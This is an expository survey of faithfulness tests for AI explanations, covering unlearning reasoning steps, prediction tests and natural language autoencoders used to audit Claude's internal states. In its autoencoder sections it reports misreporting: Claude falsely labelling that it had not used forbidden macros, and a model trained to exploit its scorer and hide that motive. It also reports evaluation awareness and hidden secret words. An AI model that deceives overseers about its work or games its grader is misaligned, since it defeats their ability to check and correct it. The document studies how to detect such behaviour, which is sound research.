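Hint tests look for reasons that a model left out of its explanation, while two other tests look for evidence that the reasons it gave are real. The first removes a stated reason from the model's memory and checks whether the answer changes. The second measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. If these tests work, passing one can support an explanation more strongly than passing a faithfulness test usually does.

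### Removing a reason from the model

Researchers often test a chain of thought by deleting or corrupting part of its text, but the model's weights may still contain the same information. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore removed the information from the weights.

One of their questions was whether Eminem would perform well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Llama 3 8B began its chain of thought by saying that he is a skilled rapper, which doesn't necessarily make him good at maths. The test works like this:

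1. Get the model's answer with a chain of thought and its answer without one. Keep the question only if the two match.
2. Split the chain into sentences.
3. Train a copy of the model to make the content words of one sentence less probable.
4. Ask the copy for an answer without any reasoning, so that the text can't put back what the training removed.
5. Do the same for every other sentence, with a fresh copy each time.

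If a copy gives a different answer, the sentence counts as faithful. The whole chain counts as faithful if at least one of its sentences does.

Tutek and colleagues ran this test on four small models, using about 230 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. Two of the datasets, ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA, contain science questions. The other two are Sports and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions like the one about Eminem. The table shows the percentage of chains that counted as faithful, with the percentage of individual sentences in brackets.

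| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40 (20) | 44 (19) | 29 (13) | 31 (14) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 (24) | 69 (30) | 65 (26) | 71 (27) |
| Mistral 7B | 40 (23) | 60 (32) | 45 (21) | 48 (22) |
| Phi-3 mini | 39 (16) | 46 (21) | 54 (25) | 22 (8) |

In 12 of the 16 combinations, unlearning changed the answer for more chains than inserting a mistake into the text did.

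### When a failure is the weaker result

Tutek and colleagues treat a changed answer as evidence of faithfulness and an unchanged one as inconclusive. An unchanged answer may mean that the chain is unfaithful, but it may also mean that the training failed to remove the information or that the model had another way to reach the answer. They therefore call their score a "lower bound" on faithfulness, provided that the changes came from a valid intervention.

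The unlearning test checks for an effect that *only* a faithful explanation should have, whereas faithfulness tests usually check for a property that every faithful explanation should have. Removing information that the model never used shouldn't change its answer, so a change in the answer is evidence that the explanation is faithful.

Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of 1,000 chains are faithful, and that unlearning changes the answer for half of the faithful chains but only 5% of the unfaithful ones. Then 150 of the 185 chains that pass are faithful, so a pass raises the chance of faithfulness from 30% to 81%. A failure lowers it only to 18%. If unlearning changed the answer for 25% of unfaithful chains instead, a pass would raise the chance to only 46%.

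### Side effects

Removing a sentence might change the answer by damaging the model. To check for this, Tutek and colleagues asked the model 20 other questions from the same dataset after each removal. On average, between 95% and 99.5% of its answers stayed the same. They also tested its general knowledge after a sample of the removals, and its accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

These checks support the results for individual sentences. With Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, for example, removing a sentence changed the answer to its own question 14% of the time, but changed only 4.3% of answers to other questions.

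The results for whole chains are less secure, because a chain passes if any one of its sentences does. StrategyQA chains have eight or nine sentences on average. If each of eight removals had an independent 4.3% chance of changing the answer by accident, the share of chains that passed by accident would be

*1 − 0.957⁸ ≈ 0.30*.

In fact, 31% of chains passed. Accidents probably explain much less of that share than the calculation suggests, since the changes evidently cluster in certain chains. (If they were independent, the 14% rate for sentences would have made about 71% of chains pass.) Still, the calculation shows that a small side effect per sentence can matter a lot for a whole chain.

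The score also depends on how strongly the researchers apply unlearning. The next table comes from a trial with Llama 3.2 3B on 30 StrategyQA questions.

| Drop in the sentence's probability | Other answers unchanged | Chains that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.9% | 23% |
| 35% | 96.7% | 70% |
| 56% | 87.7% | 83% |
| 73% | 66.3% | 97% |

Tutek and colleagues used the setting in the second row, the strongest one that left about 95% of other answers unchanged. Across all their trials, the drop in probability correlated at about 0.93 with the share of chains that passed. They take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also does more damage, so the correlation would appear even if damage caused many of the changes. In the last row, a third of the answers to other questions changed too, so 97% isn't a credible lower bound.

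Some sentences also make the test too easy to pass. In one of Tutek and colleagues' examples, removing a sentence that simply stated the model's answer made that answer less likely. Training a model not to state an answer could easily have this effect, whatever its reasons for the answer, so a chain could pass because of its conclusion instead of its reasoning.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe another limit of unlearning in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Steps in maths and code consist largely of numbers and operators that the model also needs elsewhere, so unlearning them may disrupt unrelated calculations.

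However, Sun and colleagues' main experiment gives some support to the unlearning test. They trained three small models to write chains that do better on it. In 47 of 55 comparisons, this training also improved scores on tests that alter or analyse the text, which would be surprising if the unlearning test mostly detected accidental effects. But these other tests are themselves weak measures of faithfulness, and Sun and colleagues don't claim to have shown that any of them is valid.

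### What a faithful sentence leaves out

Even if a sentence gives a real reason, the chain can omit a more important one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applied the unlearning test to chains that omitted a hint that had changed the answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains eligible for the test passed it, on all three tasks and with all three kinds of hint.

The paper counts this in the chains' favour, but it also means that anyone relying on the unlearning test alone would have approved many chains that left out the reason the answer changed. The test can only remove what the chain states, so it can't detect an influence the chain never mentions.

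The test also examines an answer that the copy gives without reasoning, whereas the chain is supposed to explain an answer given with reasoning. Tutek and colleagues keep only questions where the two answers match, because they think one can confidently say that the reasoning was the same only in those cases. But a match is weak evidence of that on StrategyQA, because its questions have only two possible answers.

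A changed answer is therefore good evidence that the model's direct answer depended on information connected with the sentence, but weaker evidence that the chain describes how the model reached its answer.

### Predicting the next answer

The prediction test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, is based on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will respond to related inputs. If a model gives a patient's age as its reason for concluding that he probably has heart disease, the observer might expect a different conclusion for a younger patient who is otherwise the same. The test works on explanations as a whole and doesn't need access to the model's parameters. It also doesn't depend on models being swayed by planted hints, which happens less often with recent models.

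The observer in their experiments is another language model, the predictor. It sees the first patient's details, the verdict and the details of a second, similar patient. It guesses the verdict on the second patient twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then compare the guesses with what the original model actually decides. The score is

*normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)*.

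Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them. The gain is

*(0.86 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.30*.

The explanations have closed 30% of the gap between the predictor's original accuracy and 100%. A gain of zero means they didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five predictors. They used 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Outside the moral dilemmas, the inputs in each pair came from existing data and differed in at most two features, so the comparisons were fairly realistic.

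The explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model. The gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 34.7%. This is strong evidence that, on these tasks, a model's explanations contain information that helps other models predict its answers.

This evidence is only about averages, though. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse (−30.4%). Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them.

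In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which is inconsistent with that principle.

### Good predictions from the wrong reasons

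An explanation could predict a model's answers well without describing how the model reaches them. Suppose a model rejects loan applicants because of their job titles, but its stated reason is low income. If low-ranking jobs and low incomes go together in the test data, the explanation will predict the model's decisions well. It will fail only for applicants whose job and income don't match, such as someone with a low-ranking job and a high income.

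Mayne and colleagues' principle makes predictive value a necessary condition. But their paper describes a gain of 1 as "perfectly faithful", which treats predictive value as sufficient.

The paper tested one rival interpretation, that any plausible explanation would help, by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gain for the top three models in each family.

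| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations did better in every family, and the paper takes this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The second column, which is at least as important, shows that explanations from a model with no access to the first one's workings provided about 90% of the gain.

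This result doesn't show whether the explanations were faithful. Two models may judge heart disease in much the same way, in which case one explanation could be accurate for both. But the explanations may also have helped just because they contained sensible medical reasoning.

A language model can do well on a prediction test by sensible reasoning alone. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) had language models explain classifiers trained on diabetes, credit and reoffending data. They scored an explanation by whether it predicted which way the classifier's estimate would move when an input changed, so guessing would score 0.5. A language model with no tools for examining the classifiers scored 0.74, higher than any system with such tools. It evidently knew enough about diabetes and credit to guess what a classifier would learn. When the researchers removed each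 classifier's most important feature and retrained it, the score fell to 0.68 according to the paper's text or 0.60 according to its results table.

Mayne and colleagues' score is better protected against this because it subtracts what the predictor can guess without the explanation. But the explanations also made predictors less likely to expect changes that didn't happen. When a model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. A note such as "This model rarely changes its answer over one or two details" might have produced some of the same improvement without giving a reason for any answer.

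General knowledge should help all the explainers, so it doesn't easily explain the small advantage of a model's own explanations. Models may be observing their own reasoning or, as Mayne and colleagues also suggest, recalling facts about themselves that they learned in training. *Would this change your answer?* by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage in a related experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each model's behaviour. After training on the same data, neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. That experiment tested direct predictions instead of explanations, so both results can be right.

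An explanation's predictive value also depends on the reader. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, the two strongest predictors gained about 5 percentage points in accuracy from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and found that the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong. An explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes the model, shouldn't depend on the reader, so it can't be the same as predictive value.

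### When prediction is enough

Many users can reply that, like the rejected loan applicant, they mainly want to know what would change the decision, not how the model computed it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) takes this view and treats predictive value as a measure of an explanation's usefulness.

Karvonen and colleagues go further and define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that researchers can test by changing the prompt, and explicitly not as a claim about the model's internal computation. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short piece of code that produces random numbers. The code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 26 of 30 attempts the model answered 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this mistake only once in 30 attempts.

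That is direct evidence that the names caused the error, and a programmer can use it without knowing how the model works internally. Tests can positively support a claim of this kind because it predicts what will happen when someone changes the names, and anyone with access to the model can check that prediction.

Positive results support an explanation method only for the kind of change that researchers tested. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to write chains of thought that make their behaviour easier to predict. Karvonen and colleagues report that this method gained 35 percentage points when the prompts contained planted hints, but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

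Predictive value is least reassuring when someone suspects that a model is hiding a motive, because the model's explanations could predict its behaviour perfectly in every ordinary case if the motive made no difference in those cases. The models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and the paper leaves open how its results relate to models that have one. It also warns that an average score may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

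## Natural language autoencoders: accurate reconstruction presented as reading thoughts

An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding a motive may try to read its internal state instead of relying on what it writes. In May 2026, Anthropic released the natural language autoencoder, a method for putting such states into English. In its built-in test, a second network tries to rebuild the state from the text alone. Success shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the state. Anthropic's announcement and some press reports treated the text as a readout of the model's thoughts.

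### From numbers to English and back

The state in question is an activation, the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two networks for each model they studied, both starting as copies of that model. The verbalizer takes in an activation where it would normally take in a word, and writes four or five short snippets about it. The reconstructor reads only these snippets and produces a new list of numbers. Training pushes both networks to reduce the error:

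*error = average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one*.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

*FVE = 1 − (error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)*.

In an invented example, always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the two networks reduce it to 0.15, so the FVE is 0.7. The FVE is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached about 0.6 to 0.8.

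Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. In their early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their scores rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of those summaries.

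Reconstruction is an unusual faithfulness test because a true description can easily fail it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives the example "The model is processing text", which is true of every activation but useless for reconstructing any of them. A low score may therefore mean that a description is vague rather than false. There is more disagreement about whether a high score means that a description is true.

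### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description explains a model's internal state. They imagine a description with an identifying clause, that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a characterizing clause, that the state is "the model deciding to soften bad news". In their example, the characterizing clause is true, but the identifying clause already gives the reconstructor everything it needs.

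| Characterizing clause | Reconstruction | Account of what the state does |
|---|---|---|
| The model is deciding to soften bad news | Equally good | True |
| None | Equally good | Missing |
| The model is estimating the reader's social class | Equally good | False |

To separate the three, a researcher would have to change the state and observe how the model's behavior changes. If suppressing the state makes the model deliver bad news more bluntly, that supports the true clause and counts against the clause about social class.

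Šekrst and Geld present this as a limiting case, since a real characterizing clause would usually shift the reconstruction a little, and might even improve it. If a model's state when it softens bad news differs from its state when it quotes an apology, mentioning the softening could help the reconstructor distinguish the two. But the clause could help without being true. The two networks train together, so "estimating social class" could become a code for softening bad news if they used it consistently.

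In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes like this in all five standard training runs on small artificial models whose true content was known. The reconstructor relied on false statements that a separately trained reconstructor mostly couldn't use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the networks probably weren't relying on exact wording. But a false claim keeps its meaning when translated into French, so these checks could miss a code of the kind Dingeto found.

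### Training on falsehoods

The best evidence that false descriptions can pass a reconstruction test comes from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from ordinary summaries by Claude, and the other from summaries in which Claude was told to make every statement false. Their final FVEs were 0.70 and 0.68, respectively. An AI judge rated 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims as true of the text, compared with 0.7% of the second's.

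The second autoencoder comes close to being a method known to be unfaithful. We can't estimate a false-pass rate from one case, but this autoencoder would almost certainly have passed any FVE threshold that the ordinary one passed.

The result may be due to the fact that the false summaries, like the ordinary ones, nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when Claude invented everything else. Another autoencoder, trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns those last words, reached an FVE of 0.67. Like Šekrst and Geld's identifying clause, the ending seems to provide most of the information needed to locate the activation, so the rest of the description can be wrong without lowering the FVE much.

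Claude Opus 4.6's autoencoder made true claims much more often. About 64% of its claims about themes were true, as were 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than either Qwen autoencoder's. The models and judges differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no reason to read FVE as a measure of truth.

### Does the score respond to truth at all?

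Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that reconstruction depends on whether the claims in a description are true. They deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any individual claim.

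Šekrst and Geld reply that these were all claims about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any characterizing clauses. They also think closeness explains the results better than truth. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. The claim is false but still points the reconstructor towards the right area, and that shouldn't count as a success in a test of truth.

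If training rewarded truth, the verbalizer should also make fewer false claims as training goes on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought this might happen, given their deletion results, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, more than 75% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

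In Lek and colleagues' experiments, the descriptions also became more informative as invented detail increased. A separate model that saw only the descriptions got better at telling apart texts on the same topic that differed in one important respect, such as who lent a book to whom. The count of unsupported claims may also be too high, because the judge checked claims against the text the model had read and could therefore mark a correct claim about what the model was planning to write as unsupported.

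Two other experiments changed claims instead of deleting them. Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims and found that only about 2% detectably affected the reconstruction, though this is a lower bound because the check misses many claims that do matter. Denamganaï measured how closely the reconstruction from each description matched the activation. The right description gave a closer match than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. In tests on 35 conversations, it gave a closer match than versions of itself with one claim falsified only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is compatible with chance.

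This result is weaker support for Šekrst and Geld's argument than it appears, because Denamganaï assumes that the autoencoder's original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported or contradicted. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, and there is no reason to expect a more accurate reconstruction from one false claim than from the other.

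### Changing the rhyme

The most convincing evidence for the method doesn't come from reconstruction scores. In one case study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of its state at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. To find out whether this reflected a plan, they intervened:

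1. Edit the description so that "rabbit" becomes "mouse", "habit" becomes "house" and "carrots" becomes "cheese".
2. Run the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor.
3. Subtract one result from the other to get the direction of the change.
4. Add that direction to Claude's state at the line break and let it finish the couplet.

When the intervention was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the state outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

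Even a 50% success rate is good evidence that the description had found something connected to the rhyme, because the prediction was specific and could easily have failed. It is weaker evidence of a *plan*, since adding a "mouse" direction might simply make the word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, it answered 42. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and pushed Claude's state in the resulting direction. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit hadn't added any numbers. (The behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce the setup through Claude's public interface.)

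Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice but point out that it might be a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, instead of a belief. The push would have the same effect in each case.

Other checks used evidence other than steering. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate method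 for tracing influences inside the model supported this.

Results from other groups are mixed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. In most cases, describing the difference between a model's activations and those of the original model revealed the word. But Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original autoencoder paper, gave descriptions to a predictor that already had the transcript, and its predictions of how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour did not improve. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered, so readers have to infer most of the causal links themselves.

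### From "suggest" to "revealed"

The technical paper is mostly careful. It states that training "does not explicitly incentivize NLA explanations to be interpretable or faithful", and that the verbalizer might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. But its abstract describes "cases where Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". That claim goes beyond the tests, which measured how often descriptions mentioned an evaluation. The rate was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use, and it moved in the expected direction when the researchers steered Claude's state or made prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same results.

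Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement, makes stronger claims than the paper. It describes activations as numbers that "encode Claude's thoughts" and says the method "does speak for itself—literally". In one case, Claude broke a rule against using macros and added a label claiming that it hadn't. The paper says the descriptions "suggest" Claude was reasoning about a grader, while the announcement says they "revealed Claude was internally thinking about how to avoid detection".

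The announcement also reports that, on a popular coding test, the descriptions indicate that Claude is "aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems". The paper warns against reading its figures this way. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the whole response as aware if any one of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. If just 0.6% of descriptions did so, independently of each other, the result would be

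*1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 26%*.

Sampling 100 tokens would raise the rate to about 45% without any change in Claude. The contrast with ordinary use, where the rate was below 1%, is still informative. But one description counted as showing awareness mentioned only that the task matched the test's format, and a model could recognise a format without believing that anyone was testing it.

Coverage elsewhere dropped most of the remaining caution. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a blog post from the site that hosts Anthropic's demonstration, Lin and Chanin (2026) write that people can "read a model's internal thoughts in plain English". Šekrst and Geld cite a report by the technology outlet 36Kr with "inner monologue exposed" in its headline, and another by GIGAZINE about turning AI models' thoughts into language.

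The announcement warns that descriptions can be wrong and that claims about Claude's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text. But it defines a good explanation as one that "leads to an accurate reconstruction". Under that definition, explanations with a higher FVE are automatically better, and a reader who takes "explanation" in its ordinary sense will assume they are also truer.

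### Hypotheses that are hard to check

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, and treating the findings as hypotheses to check by other methods. They followed this advice in their own case studies.

Šekrst and Geld think the advice works best where it is least needed, on claims that researchers can check directly. A researcher can check a claim about a rhyme by changing the rhyme, and a claim about Russian by searching the training data, but nobody can observe whether Claude believes it is being tested. Researchers know a model's hidden goals only when they have planted them, and a model in ordinary use has no planted goals.

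This objection is strong, but some checks remain possible. An auditor could suppress the state that the descriptions associate with being tested and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, its good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use, and this matters whether or not "belief" is the right word for the state.

Such a check is possible only if the descriptions mention the problem. In one experiment, automated auditors investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Auditors without access to its training data uncovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without one. This autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found signs of the motive. Descriptions from autoencoders trained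 on a later layer often mentioned the model's individual quirks but not the motive behind them. An auditor wouldn't know which layer to read in an unfamiliar model, so descriptions that mentioned no motive wouldn't be evidence that the model had none.

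## Proposals for stating faithfulness claims provisionally

When an explanation method passes a test, researchers can't conclude that it is faithful, just as an auditor who looks for a hidden motive in a model and finds none can't conclude that the model has none. Since 2020, several groups have proposed ways to make faithfulness claims match the evidence. Most of their proposals would change which experiments people run as well as how they describe the results.

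### Faithful enough, for now

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to be able to say that a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. They suggest grading a method separately for each model and task, or for each region of the input space, which could be a group of similar inputs or a single input. People could then use the method where it works, even if it fails elsewhere.

Suppose a heatmap method passes a test on 89% of film reviews, but a breakdown shows that it passes on 96% of reviews without a negation and only 61% of reviews with one. Someone looking at a heatmap for "not a bad film" would then know to be careful. The researchers would have to choose these groups before seeing the results, or check them on new reviews, because any method looks good on the inputs where it happened to pass.

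Jacovi and Goldberg left open how to calculate the grade, which is the weakest part of the proposal. A grade has to come from a test, so the test's flaws affect it too. In Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison, the smaller Falcon model passed the paraphrasing test on 99% of e-SNLI examples and the filler-token test on 0%, and neither number is its degree of faithfulness. Sun recommends treating such measures as a family, because training a model to do better on one doesn't reliably improve the others. Sun also cites a finding that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can substantially change scores on the unlearning test.

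This objection rules out a single "degree of faithfulness", but a paper can still break faithfulness down by task and input and name the test next to each score. A useful statement would be "deleting the top words lowered confidence by 0.31 in reviews without a negation" rather than "the method is 31% faithful".

Parcalabescu and Frank also write that a favourable verdict on a single explanation "could only be temporary", because researchers may not yet have found the change to the input that exposes an inconsistency. Their example is models that judge whether a conclusion follows from a premise. The models answered correctly when they saw both, and researchers took some time to realise that the models could also answer correctly without the premise. Someone talking to a chatbot can't wait that long to judge its explanation.

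A paper that treats its faithfulness verdict as provisional would date the verdict and list the changes tested. Calling the verdict "temporary" adds little, since every empirical finding is open to revision, including an unfavourable verdict that depends on a false background assumption. The list is more useful because a verdict that has survived 3,000 varied changes deserves more trust than one that has survived three.

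### Deciding in advance what would refute the claim

Leavitt and Morcos think the most important reform is to test specific hypotheses that could turn out false. They start with a vague claim about "foundation" neurons and work toward a strong prediction about curves and round objects. In an intermediate version, if a network needs the neurons that respond to particular features for its best accuracy, switching them off should lower that accuracy. Researchers can test this, but damage to almost any part of a network might have the same effect. The strong version makes general damage a less likely explanation by predicting on which images accuracy will fall and by how much. Researchers would learn something even if the prediction failed, because there is a rival hypothesis that the network represents curves by a combination of many neurons, in which case switching off that combination should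 do more harm than switching off single neurons.

Predictions like these do fail. Leavitt and Morcos describe a network with a "sentiment neuron" that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers switched that neuron off, the network still labeled sentiment almost as well.

A vague hypothesis about a heatmap is that it "highlights what matters to the model". A stronger one is that deleting the highlighted words lowers the model's confidence more than deleting the same number of emotional adjectives from a fixed list. The list doesn't use the model, so this comparison tests whether the heatmap succeeds just by highlighting emotional adjectives.

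Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, connect falsifiable claims to debugging. If an explanation correctly identifies the cause of an error, changing that cause should fix the error. They cite a model that assessed knee arthritis from X-rays using concepts chosen by medical experts. Its performance improved when experts corrected its predictions. In another case they cite, researchers studying a model on chat conversations found a feature for refusing requests, but it didn't generalise to ordinary web text.

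Lee and colleagues say that researchers making a falsifiable claim about a model's internal mechanisms must identify a part of the model that behaves consistently, predict the effects of changing it, and set clear criteria for success and failure. Researchers debugging a model would therefore have to state beforehand which outputs a repair should change and which it should leave alone. Lee and colleagues think many current explanations fall short of this standard.

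A successful repair is still limited evidence. Unplugging a lamp stops it from flickering whether or not the plug was faulty. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that, similarly, several features can influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the true cause. It helps to predict what the repair should leave unchanged as well. Unplugging the lamp would fail a test that also required the light to stay on.

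### Null models and uncertainty

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The mistake was to run many comparisons without correcting for their number. If a researcher tests 1,000 patterns of noise and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, about 50 will.

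*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model. The researchers gave 300 IMDb sentences to an untrained version of BERT with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could still predict the sentences' sentiment to some extent. On a trained model, the same result might have looked like evidence that the model had learned to recognise sentiment.

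The paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would run their whole analysis on null models as well, such as networks with the same design but random weights, and check whether the real model gives a clearly stronger result. If *B* is the number of null models and the real model beats them all, then

*p = 1 ÷ (B + 1)*.

Twenty null models are therefore enough to get *p* below 0.05. This needn't cost much, since many null models don't require any retraining.

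Beating a null model rules out only the alternative it represents, and the fixed list of emotional adjectives would probably beat random networks too. The paper calls the comparison with random networks a low bar and suggests other null models, such as partly trained networks or networks with only one block randomised.

Under the paper's proposal, researchers would also report their uncertainty, which sometimes means giving several explanations. If either adjective in "a superb, moving film" is enough for the model to classify the review as positive, then "the model relied on 'superb'" and "the model relied on 'moving'" may fit the evidence equally well, and researchers would report both.

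None of this stops researchers from choosing a task on which their favourite explanation does best. *The Dead Salmons* concedes this and asks only that they state the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses.

### Ranges instead of single scores

Error bars usually cover uncertainty from a limited sample, but not the effect of the choice of measure. After three classifiers gave different mention rates for the same chains of thought, Young proposed that papers report results from several classifiers and disclose exactly how each works. The table shows such a report for four of the models.

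| Model | Keyword patterns | Patterns, then AI judges | Claude Sonnet 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% | 75–95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.5% | 91.2% | 73.1% | 73–91% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% | 67–81% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% | 27–40% |

Seed-1.6-Flash mentions the cues least on all three classifiers. The ranges for the other three models overlap, but R1 still scores higher than MiniMax on every classifier, while the order of R1 and OLMo depends on the classifier. Papers should therefore report each classifier's score along with the range.

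The extra work costs little, since Sonnet 4 judged all 10,276 answers for $48.99 and the keyword patterns are free to run. The bigger problem is that a range covers only the classifiers someone tried. Chen and colleagues' 39% for R1, measured under somewhat different conditions, is far below the table's range of 75–95%. Treating that range as the limits of R1's possible faithfulness would repeat the mistake of treating a single score as definitive.

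### Checks that don't depend on the explanation

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans convinced a commission of experts that he could solve arithmetic problems, seemingly giving the answers by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans failed because he had been relying on the questioners' posture. Šekrst and Geld use this story in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* to show why a run of correct answers doesn't reveal how they were produced.

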